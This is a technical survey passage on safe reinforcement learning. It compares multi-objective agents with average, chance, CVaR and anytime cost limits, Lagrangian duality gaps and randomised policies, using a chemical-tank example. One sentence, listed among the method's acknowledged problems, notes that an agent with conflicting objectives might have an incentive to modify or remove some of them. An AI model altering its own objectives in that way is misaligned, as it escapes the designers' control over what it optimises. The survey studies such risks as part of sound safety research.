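Some researchers think that keeping objectives separate would make advanced AI safer. *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* (Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues, 2018) points out that the ethical, legal and safety frameworks proposed for AI all require it to consider several factors that may conflict. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued that maximising a single reward could be enough to produce general intelligence. In response, *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) argues that even if this is true, building general intelligence this way would carry an unacceptable risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour.

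In *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert explain how separate objectives might serve as safety checks on each other. A powerful agent that only maximised human happiness might keep people in a comfortable cage. If it also had to protect their autonomy, that objective would count against the cage, while the happiness objective would count against plans that left people free but miserable.

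A commenter on their essay asked whether this was just ordinary reinforcement learning with a more complicated objective, since the agent must combine its objectives somehow before it can act. Smith replied that their agent learns a separate value for each objective and combines them only when it selects an action. As the commenter also noted, people can then inspect the values and change the rule for combining them without retraining the agent. But learning separate values does not by itself stop a large gain on one objective from outweighing a loss on another.

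That protection has to come from the rule. Smith and colleagues favour one that gives diminishing credit for gains and exponentially growing penalties for losses. Suppose the agent scores a change of x on each objective as 1 − e^(−x). A plan that raises happiness by 5 and lowers autonomy by 2 has a plain sum of +3, but under this rule it scores 0.99 − 6.39 = −5.4, so the agent would choose to do nothing, which scores 0.

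Smith and colleagues acknowledge several problems with their method. Someone has to put the objectives on comparable scales, or one will dominate the rest. An agent whose objectives conflict might have an incentive to modify or remove some of them, and a very cautious agent with many objectives might never act at all. Their experimental evidence comes from simple test problems. As with Geibel and Wysotzki's error states, the method protects only what someone has listed.

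### Too many policies, and dangerous ones on the menu

A Pareto front can become too large to learn or use. If an agent can earn either (3, 0) or (0, 3) at each step, every sequence of choices has the same total across the two objectives, so none dominates another. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, each sequence has a different pair of values. Ten steps give 1,024 trade-offs, and twenty steps give more than a million.

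Adding objectives tends to enlarge the front, because a policy has to be at least as good on all of them to dominate another. If 1,000 policies get independent random scores on each objective, on average about 7 are undominated with two objectives, 29 with three and 157 with five. Hayes and colleagues mention a study that lists seventeen objectives for the purchase of a single tank. With that many, more than 990 of the 1,000 policies would be undominated, so the front would hardly narrow the choice.

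Researchers can shorten the list by dropping policies that differ only slightly from others. Roijers and colleagues describe approximate fronts in which, for every possible policy, some listed policy is at most a small amount ε worse on each objective. *Distributional multiobjective decision making* (2023) extends Pareto Q-learning to the whole distribution of returns and prunes the resulting sets, partly to keep them small enough for people to choose from.

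Even a short menu can include a dangerous policy. Aggressive is on the plant's front despite causing twenty explosions per thousand runs, and the person who chooses it may not work next to the reactor. Vamplew and colleagues count it as an advantage that a multi-policy agent can adapt almost immediately when its user's preferences change, but this also means that the dangerous policy is ready for use. If the plant had only a controller trained under a limit, an operator who wanted more yield regardless of the danger would first have to train another.

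Supporters of the multi-objective approach could reply that an engineer who sets a fixed penalty also chooses a level of danger, but without seeing it. This argument has less force against limits. The two approaches can also work together. Roijers and colleagues note that constraints take priority over ordinary objectives, so any policy that meets them all ranks above any policy that breaks one. The designer can therefore remove every policy that exceeds a limit before showing the operator the rest. With a limit of five explosions per thousand runs, the operator would choose between Cautious and Moderate. Somebody still has to set that limit in advance, but it only has to exclude the policies that nobody should be allowed to choose.

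## What should be limited: average cost, chance of failure or worst cases

Suppose policy A has a cost of 10 in every run, while policy B has a cost of 1,000 in one run out of a hundred and 0 in the others. Both have an average cost of 10, so both meet a limit of 25 on average cost. But B exceeds 25 in 1% of runs, and A never does. The average cost over the worst 1% of runs is 10 for A and 1,000 for B.

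No limit on average cost can allow A and rule out B. An agent with only this kind of limit will choose B if B earns slightly more reward, and lowering the limit below 10 rules out both policies. A rare bad run can also be much worse than B's. *BCPPO* (2026) points out that a policy that costs nothing in 95% of runs and L in the rest meets an average limit d whenever 0.05 × L is at most d. With d = 25, L can be as high as 500. If only one run in a thousand goes wrong, that run can cost 25,000.

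### Five kinds of limit

Let C be the total cost of a run and c₀, c₁, c₂, … the costs of its steps. A designer can limit

- the expected cost: E[C] ≤ d
- the chance of a high total: P(C > d) ≤ δ
- the CVaR of the cost: the average of C over the most expensive fraction α of runs is at most d
- each step: cₜ ≤ m at every step t
- the running total, at every moment and with certainty: P(c₀ + … + cₖ ≤ d for every k) = 1

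A designer can also combine limits. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) allows several chance constraints at once, each with its own cost, budget and permitted probability of exceeding that budget.

The next table applies some of these limits to A and B, with d = 25. It leaves out the stepwise limit, which depends on how a run's cost is spread over its steps.

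| Limit | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 25 | passes (10) | passes (10) |
| Chance of exceeding 25 at most 5% | passes (0) | passes (1%) |
| Chance of exceeding 25 at most 0.5% | passes (0) | fails (1%) |
| CVaR over the worst half at most 25 | passes (10) | passes (20) |
| CVaR over the worst 10% at most 25 | passes (10) | fails (100) |
| Total never above 25 | passes | fails |

A CVaR limit of d also keeps the average cost within d and limits the chance of exceeding d. The average cost of the worst runs is at least the average over all runs, so the overall average is also within d. If more than a fraction α of runs cost more than d, every run in the worst fraction α would cost more than d, and so would their average. A CVaR limit at α = 0.05 therefore keeps the chance of exceeding d at or below 5%. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) uses CVaR to adjust the Lagrange multiplier,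 which then rises faster or falls more slowly than it would with the average. Under policy B, the average cost is 15 below the limit, so an update based on the average lowers the multiplier, but the CVaR over the worst 10% of runs is 75 above the limit, so an update based on CVaR raises it.

A chance constraint ignores the size of the excess, so B would still pass a 5% limit even if each bad run had a cost of a million. The chance of exceeding a limit can also be high when the excess is small. In an example from *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021), an agent can move in each of two steps, and each move has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. If the average total cost is limited to 1.95, a policy that moves with probability 0.9 at each step is feasible. Its total cost exceeds 1.95 in 81% of runs, but only by 0.05.

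The choice of criterion matters when the cost varies in size. If the only cost is 1 for an explosion that ends the run, much of this disagreement disappears, because the average cost equals the error risk. A CVaR limit also becomes a limit on error risk, but with a different number. For example, keeping the average cost over the worst 10% of runs at or below 0.05 means keeping the error risk at or below 0.005.

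### Getting a chance limit from an average limit

Dolgov and Durfee (2003), in *Approximating Optimal Policies for Agents with Limited Execution Resources*, wanted to limit the probability that an agent runs out of something it needs, like a plane that runs out of fuel in midair. A linear program can handle a limit on average cost but not, in general, a limit on such a probability. As Geibel describes their method, they converted the second into the first with Markov's inequality, which holds for any cost that is never negative:

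P(C ≥ c′) ≤ E[C] / c′

If costs are never negative and a fraction q of runs cost at least c′, the average cost is at least q × c′. So if the agent keeps its average cost at or below p × c′, the chance that a run costs c′ or more is at most p.

The guarantee is sound, but the converted limit can be much stricter than necessary. Suppose the operator accepts a 1% chance that the cost reaches 25. The converted limit is 0.01 × 25 = 0.25. Policy B has exactly a 1% chance of reaching 25, but its average cost of 10 is 40 times the converted limit. Policy A also fails, although its cost never comes near 25, and it would pass only if the operator accepted a 40% chance. The conversion is exact when every run costs either zero or exactly c′. For example, if the operator accepts a 1% chance that the cost reaches 1,000, the converted limit is 10, which B just meets.

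With more information about the cost, the conversion rules out fewer acceptable policies. *Approximate Probabilistic Constraints and Risk-Sensitive Optimization Criteria in Markov Decision Processes* (Dolgov and Durfee, 2004) adds higher moments of the total cost, such as its variance, but this takes more computation. The variance would be enough to accept policy A, since a cost with an average of 10 and no variance cannot reach 25. Geibel suggests trying several average limits, measuring how often each resulting policy breaks the real limit in test runs, and keeping the best policy that breaks it rarely enough.

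When many agents share a resource, their total use is more predictable. de Nijs, Walraven and colleagues (2017) used Hoeffding's inequality to bound the chance that this total exceeds a limit. Suppose a hundred agents each independently use between 0 and 1 units, and 50 units in total on average. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of about 1.1% on the chance of reaching 65, whereas Markov's inequality gives only 77%. Hoeffding's bound relies on the agents being independent. If a hot day makes every agent use more, the total can exceed 65 far more often.

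### What the agent has to remember

The expected total over a run is the sum of the expected amounts at each step. Another cubic metre of coolant raises the expected total by one cubic metre however much the plant has already used, so the controller can ignore past use. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026), which studies medical-style treatment plans with a budget, proves that the probability of a high total does not split into a sum over steps.

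For example, suppose warming up the plant uses either 2 or 8 m³ of coolant, with equal probability. The controller then chooses between strong heating, which yields 10 tonnes and uses 6 m³, and gentle heating, which yields 4 tonnes and uses 1 m³. The limit is 10 m³. The table shows the best average yield in tonnes.

| Limit of 10 m³ on | Ignores coolant used so far | Remembers it |
|---|---|---|
| the average | 8.8 | 8.8 |
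| the total, in at least 80% of runs | 6.4 | 8.2 |
| the total, in every run | 4 | 7 |

Under the average limit, the controller heats strongly with probability 0.8 and uses exactly 10 m³ on average. If it ignores the past, it exceeds 10 m³ in 40% of runs. A controller without memory must always heat gently to stay within 10 m³ in every run, because it cannot tell whether 8 m³ or 2 m³ is left after the warm-up. A controller with memory heats strongly when 8 m³ is left and gently when 2 m³ is left.

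Tracking the running total of cost helps an agent respect a chance constraint, but it can also make the agent reckless. Once a run exceeds the limit, it counts as a failure whatever happens next, so the agent has no further reason to keep the cost down. A CVaR limit avoids this for runs in the worst fraction, because each extra unit of cost still counts. It also requires the running total, for the same reason as CVaR of the return.

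A stepwise limit needs no such memory, because it applies to what the agent does now. *Reinforcement Learning of Markov Decision Processes with Peak Constraints* (2019) gives the example of choosing treatments for patients while keeping other patient values within safe limits. If the designer knew which actions broke the limit, the agent could leave them out, but the agent in this paper has to find out by trying them, so some violations during learning are unavoidable. The designer can also apply a tail criterion to single steps, as *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) does with a robot's speed.

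The agent still has to look ahead, since an action that is harmless now can lead to a state where it can no longer avoid breaking the limit. For example, a car may be a safe distance from a wall but going too fast to stop in time. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, handle this with a function that is zero or less only if the agent will stay safe from the current state onwards. They also replace the single Lagrange multiplier with a neural network that sets one for each state. They argue that a single multiplier tends to make the agent too cautious where it is safe and not cautious enough near a hazard.

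### Budgets that may never run out

McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, studied limits that the running total of costs must respect at every moment in every possible run. For example, suppose a car with a 50-litre tank burns 80 litres of fuel on a trip and takes on 40 along the way. If refuelling counts as a negative cost, the total for the trip is 40 litres, which is within the tank's capacity. But if the filling station comes after 60 litres of driving, the car runs out of fuel before reaching it.

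They proved that a policy that ignores the cost so far can be arbitrarily worse than the best one, even with one state, two actions and two steps. Policies that are optimal under an average or chance limit can exceed the anytime limit by an arbitrarily large amount. Tightening those limits until the anytime limit holds can make the agent's reward arbitrarily poor.

As with static CVaR, the agent only has to remember the running total. Unlike an agent with an average limit, it never needs to randomise. If a randomised policy is certain to stay within the budget, every action it might take must be safe, so the agent can just take the best one.

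To find the optimal policy, McMahan and Zhu start from a total cost of zero and work forwards, listing every pair of state and total cost that the agent could reach using only actions that cannot break the budget at that step. Each pair becomes a state in a larger problem, which any ordinary reinforcement learning method can solve. If all costs are non-negative whole numbers and the budget is 30, each original state appears in at most 31 pairs. If the costs have many decimal places, the number of possible totals can double at every step. With 15 steps and random costs, the exact method took about a minute.

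This growth is hard to avoid because the problem contains the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. The agent is offered one item at each step and can take it or leave it. Taking it earns its value as reward and adds its weight to the cost, and the bag's capacity is the budget. Finding the best policy is therefore NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. With two or more limits, even finding a policy that respects them all is NP-hard, so accepting a lower reward does not make the problem easier. A limit on average cost, by contrast, gives a linear program, which algorithms can solve in polynomial time.

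A little slack in the budget does help. McMahan and Zhu's approximate method rounds each cost down to a multiple of some small unit, so that far fewer totals are possible. The agent then earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the true budget, but may overspend slightly. With up to 10% overspending allowed, the method solved 100-step problems in about two seconds. A designer who cannot accept any overspending can shrink the budget first, but this may greatly reduce the reward. For example, if the bag holds 10 and the most valuable item weighs 10, an agent that plans for 9 has to leave it behind. In McMahan and Zhu's random test problems, however, the loss was small.

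*Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) extended this to a broad class of limits that includes average, chance and anytime limits. For all of them, a polynomial-time algorithm can match the best value if it may exceed the limit by a small amount, and no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more unless P = NP. The hardness results are therefore a weaker reason to avoid strict limits than they seem, at least when the designer knows the model and can tolerate a small overrun.

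### Average and tail limits in experiments

Yang and colleagues showed in 2021 that policies like B can emerge from ordinary training. They trained a simulated robot to reach a goal while avoiding hazardous areas, with a cost of 1 for each step inside one. They compared soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm, with a Lagrangian version that limits the average cost to 15, and with their own method, WCSAC, which limits the CVaR to 15. The table gives the results of 300 test runs for each method.

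| Training | Average cost | Worst 10% | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no limit | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, average limit | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, worst 90% | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, worst half | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, worst 10% | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

When the limit was on average cost, about 99% of the total cost came from the worst tenth of the runs. The cost of that tenth was more than twice as high as for the agent that ignored cost. The strictest CVaR limit reduced the cost of the worst tenth by a factor of ten. It also reduced the return, but the drop was small compared with a random policy's return of −20.1.

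The criterion cannot explain the whole difference between WCSAC and SAC-Lagrangian. The version of WCSAC that limits the CVaR over the worst 90% of runs is limiting something close to the average, yet it had under a third of SAC-Lagrangian's average cost and a higher return. WCSAC also assumes that the total cost follows a normal distribution, which is a poor fit when most runs have zero cost. For policy B, this assumption gives a CVaR over the worst 1% of about 275, but the true value is 1,000.

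Later methods avoid assuming that costs follow a normal distribution. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares the costs of recent runs with a reference distribution that describes acceptable behaviour. The agent trains only for reward while the costs stay close enough to that distribution, and only to reduce cost when they don't. Its underlying training algorithm is constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits the average cost, so a comparison with plain CPO helps show what SteinGate adds. Chemingui and colleagues also tested EVO, which models the extreme costs directly. The next table shows the share of runs with costs within a limit of 25 late in training, and the average return of those runs.

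| Task | CPO | EVO | SteinGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 26%, 19.2 | 99%, 3.7 | 99%, 9.8 |
| CarGoal1 | 26%, 22.9 | 100%, 3.2 | 100%, 12.7 |
| PointCircle1 | 78%, 47.2 | 99%, 44.3 | 99%, 46.2 |
| CarCircle1 | 58%, 18.2 | 100%, 15.6 | 100%, 16.8 |

Keeping nearly every run within the limit reduces return more on some tasks than on others. SteinGate's return was 2% lower than CPO's on PointCircle1 and 8% lower on CarCircle1, but about half of CPO's on the two tasks where a robot has to reach goals among hazards. SteinGate treats all costs above the limit as equal, so these results show how often runs exceeded 25, but not by how much.

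Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks with an average cost limit of 25. The average cost of the worst 10% of runs ranged from 110 to 455. Most of these policies also broke the average limit, so their high tail costs are weak evidence that an average is the wrong thing to limit. The clearest case was CPO on PointGoal1, which met the limit with an average cost of 19 but averaged 139 in its worst 10% of runs, though it earned little reward.

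Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stricter training methods on PointGoal1, including a CVaR estimate for every state and a penalty for exhausting a budget that the agent could see. As they tightened the constraint, the reward fell towards zero, but the worst tenth of runs still cost more than about 130. This doesn't necessarily contradict SteinGate's 99%. If the remaining 1.3% of its runs cost 200 each, they alone would add 26 to the average of the worst tenth, enough to fail Tetteh and Fleming's test. SteinGate also trained for ten million steps, while most of Tetteh and Fleming's agents trained for one million.

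The tail was much easier to control on four tasks where simulated robots had to run without going too fast. Tetteh and Fleming's method, which penalises the worst quarter of predicted costs, kept the CVaR within 25 in every training run on three of them. But when they penalised the average predicted cost instead on two of these tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper, every policy was still safe. In single training runs, an ordinary Lagrangian method with a lower limit on average cost also kept the tail within the limit.

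These results suggest that the available policies matter more than the criterion. A running robot can keep its speed below the threshold in every run and still earn a high reward, so policies like A exist and a strict average limit is enough to find them. In the navigation tasks, each run has a new layout of hazards, and safe runs with a high reward were rare or absent. Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge that other differences between the two groups of tasks could also explain the results.

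### Matching the limit to the danger

An average limit suits a cost that someone can pool across runs, such as a coolant bill. Policy B's average cost per run over 10,000 runs will be between 8 and 12 about 95% of the time, so an accountant has little reason to prefer A. A robot needs an anytime limit on its battery use because it cannot pool that use across runs. Energy saved on Monday does not help if the battery dies on Tuesday. Stepwise limits suit equipment that breaks as soon as it exceeds a threshold, such as a motor under too much torque.

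A chance constraint suits harm that begins at a threshold and hardly grows beyond it, as when a tank overflows into a drain. CVaR is better when the harm keeps growing, as with a toxic leak, because it also accounts for the size of the leak. Many plants need several of these limits at once.

The benchmark tasks are harder to classify. Whether 100 steps in a hazardous area in one run are worse than 10 steps in each of ten runs depends on the hazard. The single long exposure is probably no worse if the hazard is a puddle, but it may be much worse if the hazard is radiation and the robot carries a person. Classifying a task therefore requires finding out how the harm grows with the cost, which comparing training algorithms cannot show.

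Experiments could show whether training with a tail limit yields more reward than training with an average limit strict enough to produce an equally good tail. This would require training the same algorithm both ways, adjusting the average limit until the tails match, and comparing the rewards. Tetteh and Fleming came close to this comparison when they replaced the tail penalty with an average, but they tested only two tasks with three training runs each, and they fixed the weight on cost in advance.

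Such a comparison also needs many more test runs than researchers usually do. In a test of 100 runs, policy B has a 37% chance of showing no cost at all, and would then look better than A on every measure. To be 95% confident that the chance of a bad run is below 1%, one needs about 300 runs without a failure. For a chance below one in 10,000, one needs about 30,000. Bad runs are also rare in training, so the agent has few to learn from, but it can learn from near misses as well. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) limits the CVaR of a run's cost. The robot incurs a cost whenever it comes within a danger distance of an obstacle, and the run ends only at a shorter collision distance.

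## Whether a weighted sum can find the best policy within a limit

Many of the methods described so far enforce a limit with a weighted sum. Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm raises the weight on value until the error risk gets too high, and a Lagrangian learner adjusts the penalty weight until the agent meets the limit. Both assume that at some weight, the best policy within the limit also has the highest weighted score, but sometimes no such weight exists.

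### A policy that no weight selects

Suppose a controller picks one of three actions at the start of each run, and the error state is an overflowing tank. The limit on error risk is 0.10. The last three columns give the weighted score ξV − ρ.

| Action | Value (tonnes) | Error risk | ξ = 0.01 | ξ = 0.02 | ξ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 0.10 | −0.06 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
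| C | 10 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

B is the best action within the limit, but it never has the highest score. A scores highest when ξ is below 0.02, and C does when ξ is above it. B scores higher than A only when ξ is above 0.025, where C scores higher than both. An algorithm that raises ξ from 0, however small its steps, therefore starts with A, switches to C, and goes back to A because C breaks the limit. The controller then produces nothing, although it could have produced 4 tonnes with B.

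A controller that tosses a fair coin before each run to choose between A and C does even better than B. It produces 5 tonnes on average, with an error risk of exactly 0.10.

A graph with risk on the horizontal axis and value on the vertical axis shows why the weighted sum never selects B. For a given ξ, all points with the same score lie on a straight line with slope 1/ξ. As this line moves upwards, the last point it touches is the policy with the highest score. The line from A to C passes one tonne above B, so the moving line always passes B while A, C or both are still above it. B is on the Pareto front, because neither A nor C dominates it, but it lies in a dent in the front. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning have known since at least 2008 that weighted sums miss policies in such dents, whatever the weights.

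### The duality gap

The Lagrangian score for this problem is V − λ(ρ − 0.10). If a policy meets the limit, ρ − 0.10 is zero or negative, so its score is at least V. The highest score at any λ is therefore an upper bound on the value of any feasible policy.

| λ | A | B | C | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5 | 4 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 50 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 75 | 7.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

The best multiplier is the one that gives the lowest bound. Here that is λ = 50, which gives a bound of 5 tonnes. The duality gap is the difference between this bound and the value of the best feasible policy. The gap is 0 if the controller may randomize, because it can then achieve 5 tonnes, and 1 tonne if it must be deterministic, because it can then achieve only 4.

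Paternain and colleagues proved that the duality gap is zero for a large class of constrained MDPs, including ones with continuous states and actions. In this class, the agent may randomise, and reward and cost have the same discount factor. The theorem requires that rewards and costs are bounded and that some policy meets every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition).

Their proof is based on how the best achievable value changes with the limit. Averaging the discounted visit counts of the best policies under two different limits gives the visit counts of some other policy. Since value and cost are both sums over visit counts, that policy has the average value and the average cost of the original two. The best value under a limit halfway between is therefore at least the average of the two best values, so the curve of best value against the limit is concave. At any point on a concave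 curve, there is a straight line that touches the curve and never passes below it, and the slope of that line is the right λ.

Averaging visit counts is different from averaging action probabilities. Suppose one policy waits in its starting state forever and another leaves at once, with γ = 0.9. The first spends 10 discounted steps waiting, and the second spends 1 step leaving. The average is 5 steps of waiting and 0.5 of leaving, so the policy that matches it leaves with probability 0.5/5.5, or 1 in 11, at each step. Averaging the action probabilities would instead give a policy that leaves with probability 0.5 at each step, which spends only about 0.9 discounted steps waiting.

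Slater's condition ensures that the right multiplier, λ, is finite. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a bound on λ that a designer can sometimes calculate. For any policy that stays below the limit, the right λ is at most the value the policy gives up, compared with the best feasible policy, divided by its distance from the limit. Policy A gives up 5 tonnes and stays 0.10 below the limit, so λ is at most 50, which is the right value in this case.

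A neural network may not be able to represent the best policy exactly, but Paternain and colleagues showed that a sufficiently flexible network can make the resulting gap arbitrarily small. If the network's action probabilities differ from the ideal ones by a total of at most ε in every state, the shares of visits differ by at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 in the action probabilities can lead to an error of up to 0.1 in the shares of visits. This result concerns what a network can represent, and training may still fail to find a close approximation.

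### The right multiplier can still give the wrong policy

When the gap is zero, the right multiplier gives the best value, but an agent trained with that multiplier may not find the best policy. At λ = 50, A, C and every mixture of them score 5. An ordinary learner will typically return A, which produces nothing, or C, which has twice the permitted risk. A slightly lower λ always gives C, and a slightly higher one always gives A.

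Ding and colleagues use the term "scalarization fallacy", from the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), for the belief that a fixed multiplier λ solves the constrained problem. For any fixed λ, the weighted score defines an ordinary MDP, and every finite ordinary MDP has a deterministic optimal policy. So if all the best policies for the constrained problem are randomised, then at the right λ some deterministic policy has the same weighted score as they do but does not solve the constrained problem.

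The blog post compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays all three moves equally often, Alice wins and loses equally often whatever she does. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper, so only the even mixture is safe for her. In the tank example, the opponent chooses λ and tries to minimize the Lagrangian score. Against A, the opponent can lower the score to 0 by setting λ to 0. Against C, raising λ lowers the score without bound. Against the fair coin, the score is 5 for every λ, so the opponent cannot lower it.

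This suggests that a learner should keep changing λ while it trains, as Lagrangian methods do. But the policy may then keep switching between A and C, just as the coolant controller never settled on one policy. The blog post argues that most researchers make this worse by letting the policy adapt faster than λ. In a small noiseless simulation with one state and two actions, this made the policy oscillate between its extremes. When λ adapted faster, the policy settled on the right mixture, though slowly and with some oscillation. The post acknowledges that a complete analysis was missing, and a simulation this small is weak evidence about neural networks.

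Ding and colleagues proved that two other methods bring the final policy, not just the average over training, close to the best one. One adds a small bonus for randomness, which breaks the tie. In the tank example, if the bonus is 0.5 times the entropy (a standard measure of randomness) and λ is 50, the best policy chooses A and C with probability 0.47 each and B with probability 0.06. It produces 4.94 tonnes at an error risk of 0.10. The bonus slightly lowers the value but gives the agent a single policy to converge to. The other method extrapolates slightly ahead when it updates the policy and the multiplier, which damps the oscillation without a bonus.

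### Keeping the multiplier running after training

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that the problem can arise in a simple task. A robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it has to move to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. The best policy is to choose between the two available moves with equal probability, so that the robot spends a third of its time in each place.

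Now suppose that the robot earns 1 point per step at the base and a fixed number of points in each region. No choice of these fixed weights teaches the robot its task. If both regions are worth less than 1, the robot spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little time for the regions. If one region is worth more than 1 and more than the other, the robot stays there forever. If both are worth exactly 1, every policy earns the same, so the reward doesn't favor any of them.

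Their remedy adds the multiplier λ to the state. In training, the agent learns a good policy for each of many values of λ, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. After deployment, λ keeps changing according to the usual update rule, and the agent switches policies accordingly. The multiplier records how far the agent has fallen behind on each requirement.

In the tank example, suppose λ starts at 48 and changes after each run by 120 times the difference between the chosen action's risk and the limit. The controller first chooses C, which raises λ to 60. It then chooses A, which lowers λ back to 48. The controller keeps alternating, so it averages 5 tonnes at an error risk of 0.10 without choosing at random.

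Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved that, under conditions like those of the zero-gap theorem, the long-run averages meet every limit with probability 1. The average reward falls short of the best possible by at most ηD²/2, where η is the step size for λ and D is the largest possible deviation from a limit. In the tank example, η is 120 and D is 0.10, so the shortfall is at most 120 × 0.10² / 2 = 0.6 tonnes.

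They tested the method on a robot that had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. The robot met all four requirements in all 100 runs of 200,000 steps each. It had no other goal in this test, so the result does not show how much reward the method gives up. In the simpler three-place task, they compared the method with a standard one that continues to train its policy as λ changes. The standard method took roughly 8,000 rounds to react after λ crossed the point at which the policy should have switched, so it fell further behind on its requirements.

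A long-run average is a weak guarantee against rare accidents, which may be acceptable for small spills but not for explosions. The calculation above assumes that the risk of each action is known. If the controller counts actual overflows instead, each safe run lowers λ by 12 and each overflow raises it by 108. With λ starting at 48, the controller would choose C until the tank overflowed. If that happened in the first run, it would then choose A for nine runs before choosing C again.

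Another option is to store the policies the learner passes through during training and draw one at random before each run. This is easy with A and C. With neural networks, it could mean storing thousands of policies, although a mixture of two is enough for a single limit if one can identify the right two.

### Where the theorem extends and where it fails

Randomising the policy closes the gap, but this is unnecessary in some systems because the environment is already random enough. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (Rozada, Ding and colleagues, 2024) proves that the gap is zero even for deterministic policies if states and actions are continuous and no single state has a positive probability, either at the start or after a step. Physical systems with continuous random disturbances usually satisfy these conditions.

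For example, suppose the tank's temperature varies continuously from run to run but affects neither the yield nor the risk. A controller that chooses C whenever the temperature is above its median, and A otherwise, is deterministic, but it still chooses each action half the time and earns 5 tonnes at an error risk of 0.10. If the temperature does matter, a good controller can do better than a coin flip by choosing C when C is safer. As with randomised policies, knowing the right multiplier is not enough to find the policy, so Rozada and colleagues add terms to the score that favour small actions and small multipliers. Their convergence proof needs further assumptions about the shape of the value functions.

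The theorem can fail when the designer does not know exactly how the system behaves and wants the limit to hold in the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states. The agent earns 1 point per step in the first state but must spend some time in the second. In the first state it can stay or try to leave, and an attempt succeeds with an unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75. It always returns from the second state to the first.

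The worst case for the reward is when attempts to leave usually succeed, but for the requirement it is when they usually fail. The reward and the requirement are therefore averaged under different probabilities, so the proof by averaging visit counts no longer works. With γ = 0.5 and a requirement of at least 0.1 discounted steps in the second state, the formulas give a best value of 1.727, while the weighted sum with the best multiplier gives 1.755.

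This gap is only about 1.6%, and it depends on when the agent randomises. Their policies randomise at every step. An agent that chose at random once, before the run, between always trying to leave and never trying could reach 1.755 in this example. Ma and colleagues note that another group proved a zero gap for uncertain models by allowing a different set of policies. They also point out that a Lagrangian method may still find a good policy when the gap is positive. Their own method, a variant of constraint-rectified policy optimisation, does not use multipliers.

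### Whether to allow the coin toss

Many designers refuse to use randomised policies, especially where accidents are possible. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Rozada and colleagues write that random actions are often ruled out in safety-critical work, and Lee and colleagues require a deterministic policy for the same kind of robot. The blog post adds that if a website chooses at random what each customer sees, its owner will find it hard to explain or take responsibility for any particular decision. Recording the random numbers makes a decision reproducible, but the only explanation for it is still chance.

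In the tank example, a controller that tosses a coin between A and C has an average error risk of 0.10, but half of the runs have a risk of 0.20, and the operator can know this before the run begins. Anyone working near the tank during one of those runs could reasonably object that the limit has been broken. If the limit is meant to protect the people present in each run, the coin toss is not allowed and B is the best choice. The coin toss is as safe as B, and yields a tonne more, if the limit is meant to cap the number of overflows per year.

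Randomised policies can also be safer in practice. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an agent that learns only from a fixed set of recorded data. In its experiments, randomised policies kept to the limits much better than deterministic ones. The paper's conjectured explanation is that a deterministic policy may have to meet the limit with an action that does not appear in the data, where its estimate of the cost is unreliable. For example, if the data contain only gentle and strong heating, a randomised policy can mix the two, but a deterministic one has to try an untested setting in between.

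The blog post shows that the loss from ruling out randomisation can be as large as the difference between the best and the worst policy, although it was rarely important in the random problems that Geibel tested. Deterministic policies are also harder to compute. A linear program finds the best randomised policy efficiently, but even deciding whether any deterministic stationary policy meets the limits is NP-hard.

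The proof in the blog post turns a map into a constrained MDP. Each city is a state and each road is an action. The agent gets 1 point whenever it leaves its home city, and the discount factor is ½. With four cities, repeating a round trip through all of them forever is worth 16/15. Repeating a round trip through three is worth 8/7, and shorter trips are worth even more. A lower and an upper limit can together require a value of exactly 16/15, and a policy with that value must visit every city once before it returns home. Deciding whether such a tour exists is NP-complete.

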